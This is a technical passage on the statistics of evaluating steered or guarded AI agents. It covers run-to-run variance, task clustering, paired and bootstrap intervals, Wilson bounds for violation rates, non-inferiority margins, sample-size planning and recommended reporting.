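Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The share of problems an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Results varied even for the agents run at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model always pick its most likely next token. One of these agents solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

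Repeating the same tasks reduces this noise but can't show how the agent would do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance between the tasks' true success probabilities and w is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts shrink only the second term. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of 30 tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average is 50%, with these margins of error, in percentage points:

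| Attempts per task | For new tasks of the same kind | For these 30 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±18 | ±11 |
| 10 | ±15 | ±3 |
| 100 | ±14 | ±1 |

Treating the 300 episodes in the middle row as independent gives an interval of ±6 points. That is far too narrow for new tasks, because ten attempts at one task provide much less information about other tasks than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

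The same problem arises with any related episodes, such as several variations of one ScienceWorld task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured its size on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate. According to a 2026 study by Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

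The right unit to count depends on the claim:

| Claim | Unit to count |
|---|---|
| This agent does as well with steering on these tasks | Repeated attempts at each task |
| It would do as well on new tasks of these types | Task instances, grouped by type |
| It would do as well on new types of task, or new games | Task types, or games |
| This way of training or building agents works | Training runs |

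The last row matters for penalties, learned guards and steering vectors, because each run produces a different agent. When Zhao and colleagues built their guards three times from the same evidence, only 2 of 20 task types got the same kinds of rule each time, although the guards agreed on 86% of individual decisions. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving experiments, a new reward signal made training 2.4 times faster in a single pilot run, but the effect changed sign when they repeated the identical configuration.

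### Pairing by task

If the steered and unsteered agents attempt the same tasks, the experimenter can subtract their scores task by task and calculate the interval from the differences. This removes the variation due to some tasks being harder than others. With dᵢ for the difference on task i, d̄ for the average difference and n for the number of tasks, the standard error is

√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

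Pairing results by game can make a confidence interval much narrower. Hendrycks and colleagues published the completion rates of their steered and unsteered agents in each of the 25 Jiminy Cricket games. The average change was −0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.8 to +1.7 if we ignore the pairing and from −0.44 to +0.35 if we pair by game. Pairing helps this much because games that were hard for one agent were also hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.95 between their completion rates.

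In a text environment, paired runs should share the task type, variation and starting state. The agents' randomness remains, so it helps to average several attempts per task before taking the difference between agents. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

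Lowering the temperature can't replace averaging over repeated attempts, because it changes the agent's behavior and, as Miller shows, can increase the variation between questions. For example, if a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at temperature zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Averaging repeated attempts can't remove that extra variation.

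### Resampling both measures together

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A program draws groups from the experiment at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. Each drawn group includes all its episodes for both agents, with their rewards and violations. The program then recalculates the result from the drawn groups. It repeats the drawing and calculation thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

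Here are invented results for four task types:

| Task type | Change in score | Change in violation rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling | −20 | −80 |
| Thermometer | +30 | −90 |
| Plants | 0 | 0 |
| Circuits | −4 | −30 |
| Average | +1.5 | −50 |

One resample might contain boiling twice, plants and circuits, with average changes of −11 in score and −47.5 points in violations. Another might contain the thermometer twice, plants and circuits, with average changes of +14 and −52.5. The experimenter can plot thousands of such pairs, read both intervals from the plot, and see whether larger cuts in violations go with larger losses of reward. Four groups are far too few for a real interval, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on a single task type.

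In the Jiminy Cricket data, the changes in harm and completion were almost uncorrelated across games (about −0.01), so games in which steering prevented more harm did not generally lose more completion.

Reward and violations can be resampled together only if both are measured in the same episodes. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) tests office agents on 20 ordinary tasks and 24 safety tasks, and reports performance and safety separately. Among the five best models on one agent framework, success rates ranged from 53% to 63% and unsafe action rates from 7% to 23%, with no consistent relation between the two. Each measure could be given a confidence interval, but because they come from different tasks, they can't show whether unsafe actions helped the agents succeed.

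*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a different bootstrap for agents that learn to play games. It keeps the set of games fixed and resamples the training runs within each game. The resulting intervals suit claims about those games, but not about new ones. The paper also found that the intervals are too narrow with only three runs per game.

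They prefer to summarise scores by the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, but it could be misleading here. If a guard's main benefit is to prevent a few ScienceWorld episodes from ending at −100, the interquartile mean might discard those episodes.

A simpler alternative is to average the attempts at each task and apply the ordinary formula to the task averages, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses decades-old statistical methods for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

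### Violation rates near zero

The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate p observed over n trials is p ± 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the agent commits no violations, this gives 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to commit one.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error for that true rate. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of episodes and z = 1.96, its limits are

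( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

For the unguarded ScienceWorld agent in Zhao and colleagues' audit, 14 violations in 20 episodes give an interval from 48% to 85%.

When there are no violations, there is also an exact bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 2.5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval:

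1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The guarded agent committed no violations in 20 episodes, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 17%. With no violations in 60 episodes, the upper limit would be 6%.

These figures assume independent episodes. The 20 audited episodes probably came from ten task types with two episodes each. If both episodes of a type always turned out the same way, there would be only ten independent results, and the upper limit on the guarded agent's violation rate would be 31%. The guard very probably reduced violations, since even that limit is below the lower end of the unguarded agent's range (40% with ten results). But the audit can't show that violations became rare.

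Showing that violations are very rare takes many episodes. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 1% of episodes, using a one-sided limit, an experimenter needs 299 episodes without a single violation. If one violation occurs, the number rises to 473. The result applies only to the kinds of task in the test and to violations that the checker can detect.

Per-action rates need more care because violations often cluster within episodes. The invented agent from the fridge example left the door open 8 times in 200 actions, all in one of its ten episodes. Treating the actions as independent gives a Wilson interval of 2.0% to 7.7%. Resampling whole episodes gives 0% to 12%, because some resamples leave out the bad episode and others contain it three times. If no episode has a violation, every resample gives zero, so the exact bound is better.

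### Three published comparisons

The published figures are detailed enough to calculate intervals for three experiments described earlier. A negative change in reward means the first-named agent did worse.

| Comparison | Sample | Change in reward (95% interval) | Change in violations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket: threshold penalty against no steering | 25 games, paired | −0.04 (−0.44 to +0.35) | −1.23 (−2.14 to −0.32) |
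| RLVP on TerminalBench: penalty against task reward only | 5 seeds each, unpaired | −0.025 (−0.13 to +0.08) | −3.05 (−3.9 to −2.2) |
| MetaAct in ScienceWorld: automatic guards against hand-written ones | 3 seeds, paired | +0.67 (−12.8 to +14.1) | Not available |

In both experiments that measured violations, the evidence that violations fell is much stronger than the evidence about reward.

The Jiminy Cricket interval is narrow in percentage points, but not relative to the unsteered agent's completion rate of only 3.68%. A loss of 0.44 points would be 12% of that rate, or 16% of the agent's lead over a random agent. The interval also treats the 25 games as a sample of similar games. Two of them, Starcross and Moonmist, account for more than half of the total fall in immorality, so the interval for violations is only approximate.

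In Li and Shi's RLVP experiment, the unpenalised agent's success rate was 0.122. The confidence interval for the penalty's effect ranges from eliminating that success to increasing it by more than half, so these data don't show whether the penalty is harmless or ruins the agent's performance.

In the MetaAct comparison, the average of the three differences (+6.8, −1.4 and −3.4 points) has a standard error of 3.1. With so few seeds, the experimenter has to multiply the standard error by 4.30 instead of 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 25 games, the multiplier is 2.06. Adding even two or three seeds would narrow the interval a lot.

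Zhao and colleagues also report the share of the hand-written guards' benefit that the automatic guards recovered. In WebShop they estimated 78%, with an interval from −283% to 475%. This kind of ratio is unstable when the benefit in the denominator could be close to zero, so a difference in points is usually a better measure.

### Showing that the cost is small

If an interval includes zero, researchers often write that there was no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that steering did not reduce reward. A small or noisy experiment will usually show no significant difference even when the true loss is large, and a huge experiment can show a significant loss that is too small to matter.

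A non-inferiority test deals with both problems. Before the experiment, the researchers fix a margin, which is the largest reward cost that they would accept. They then calculate an interval for the reward cost. Only if the whole interval lies below the margin do they conclude that the cost is acceptable. With a margin of three points, there are four main outcomes:

| 95% interval for the reward cost | Conclusion |
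|---|---|
| −0.4 to 2.3 | Acceptable, and possibly zero |
| 0.5 to 2.3 | Acceptable, but probably not zero |
| −14.1 to 12.8 | Inconclusive |
| 4.0 to 9.0 | Too high |

The first and third rows are real results from Zhao and colleagues, who used a three-point margin to compare automatic guards with hand-written ones. In WebShop, the automatic guards scored 1.5, 1.0 and 0.4 points lower on the three seeds. The average loss was about one point, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, 2.3 points, is within the margin. In ScienceWorld, the average difference favoured the automatic guards, but the interval was far too wide to support any conclusion.

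Both WebShop agents had guards, so the result doesn't show that obeying rules lowers reward by less than three points. If the hand-written guards lowered reward by three points, the automatic ones could lower it by up to 5.3 points relative to an unguarded agent and still pass. The three seeds also used the same 100 shopping tasks, so the interval covers only new runs on those tasks.

A sensible margin depends on how well the unsteered agent does. Three points would be far too wide in Jiminy Cricket, where replacing the agent with a random one lowers completion by only 2.8 points. An experimenter could instead set the margin as a share of the unsteered agent's lead over a random agent. The Jiminy Cricket result would pass with a margin of 20% of that lead but fail with one of 10%, so the margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

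To show that steering works without losing too much reward, an experimenter has to show both that violations fell and that the drop in reward is below the margin. Since both tests must succeed, each can use the usual 5% error rate. But trying several steering strengths and reporting any that succeeds makes a false success more likely. With five independent tests of useless settings, the chance of at least one is 23%. The experimenter should correct for this unless the strength was chosen on separate tasks.

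### How many episodes

Detecting a small loss of reward takes far more data than detecting a large fall in violations. For two agents tested on separate sets of episodes, the number needed per agent is about

n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference (80% power) in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

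Suppose steering cuts the violation rate from 40% to 20% and the success rate from 50% to 45%. The formula gives 79 episodes per agent to detect the change in violations, but about 1,560 to detect the change in success. An experimenter who planned only for violations and ran 79 episodes per agent would have about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the drop in success. They would probably report a significant fall in violations and no significant change in performance, even though the agent had lost a tenth of its successes.

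Pairing can considerably reduce the number of tasks needed, which then depends on how many tasks change outcome when steering is switched on. If 10% of tasks go from success to failure and 5% go from failure to success, about 460 tasks are enough, with each agent attempting every task once. If 25% of tasks change outcome and the net loss is still five percentage points, about 780 are needed. Some of these changes come from randomness in the agents, so testing more consistent agents takes fewer tasks.

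The ScienceWorld experiments were much smaller. Judging by the widths of the intervals Zhao and colleagues give for three models, 60 paired episodes can reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 13 points. Detecting a three-point difference would take roughly 640 to 1,190 paired episodes.

For methods that train or build a new agent each time, the number of runs matters too. Zeng and colleagues estimate that detecting a true difference of 3.4 percentage points between two methods takes about 19 runs of each on ALFWorld and 23 on TerminalBench. Their methods improve agents instead of constraining them, so the figures may not apply exactly to constraint methods. Judging by these estimates, though, the three to five seeds in most steering experiments are probably too few to detect a small loss of reward.

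### What ± means

Published tables use ± for several different quantities. If an experiment has five seeds and the standard deviation of their scores is 10, the same result could appear as ±10 (standard deviation), ±4.5 (standard error) or ±12.4 (95% confidence interval).

For Li and Shi's penalised agent, a success rate of 0.097 with a standard deviation of 0.060 corresponds to a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.17. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) uses ± for standard errors grouped by task in its descriptive results and reports confidence intervals separately. It also warns that, with only three repeats per task, its 95% intervals may not reach 95% coverage.

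The figures in Mujtaba and colleagues' main table are easier to misread. Their agents mixed at α = 0.5 scored 15.6 ± 0.5 points, where 0.5 is the standard deviation across agents steered against different kinds of behaviour. This small spread shows that the choice of target made little difference to the average score. All of the agents played the same ten games, so the spread doesn't measure how much the score would change with other games or new training runs, and the true uncertainty could be many times larger.

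### A model results table

The table below uses invented numbers to show how an experiment could report its results. Each agent attempts the same 300 tasks, ten from each of 30 types. The intervals for changes come from resampling whole task types. The researchers fixed a non-inferiority margin of four points in advance.

| Agent | Mean score | Episodes with a violation | Safe success rate | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in violation rate, points (95% interval) |
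|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Random | 6 | 12% | 1% | – | – |
| Unsteered | 52 | 35% | 22% | – | – |
| Steered, strength 1 | 51 | 18% | 31% | −1 (−3.2 to +1.2) | −17 (−23 to −11) |
| Steered, strength 2 | 49 | 6% | 35% | −3 (−5.4 to −0.6) | −29 (−36 to −22) |
| Steered, strength 4 | 38 | 2% | 26% | −14 (−18.1 to −9.9) | −33 (−41 to −25) |

Strength 1 roughly halves the violations with an acceptable loss of reward. Strength 2 has the highest safe success rate, but it could lose as much as 5.4 points of reward, so it doesn't pass the test. Strength 4 prevents few further violations and loses much more reward.

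A full report should also let readers check the calculation. It should include:

- the number of task types, tasks, attempts per task and training runs, and which of these the intervals resample;
- reward and violations for every agent, with intervals, using the Wilson interval or the exact bound for rates near zero;
- the safe success rate;
- paired differences from the unsteered agent, for both reward and violations;
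- the non-inferiority margin, and when the researchers fixed it;
- every steering strength they tried, including those they rejected;
- results for idle, random and unsteered agents;
- a comparison of the unsteered agent with a second run of itself, like the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, to show how large a difference appears when nothing has changed;
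- the reward and violations of each episode, so that others can recalculate the intervals.
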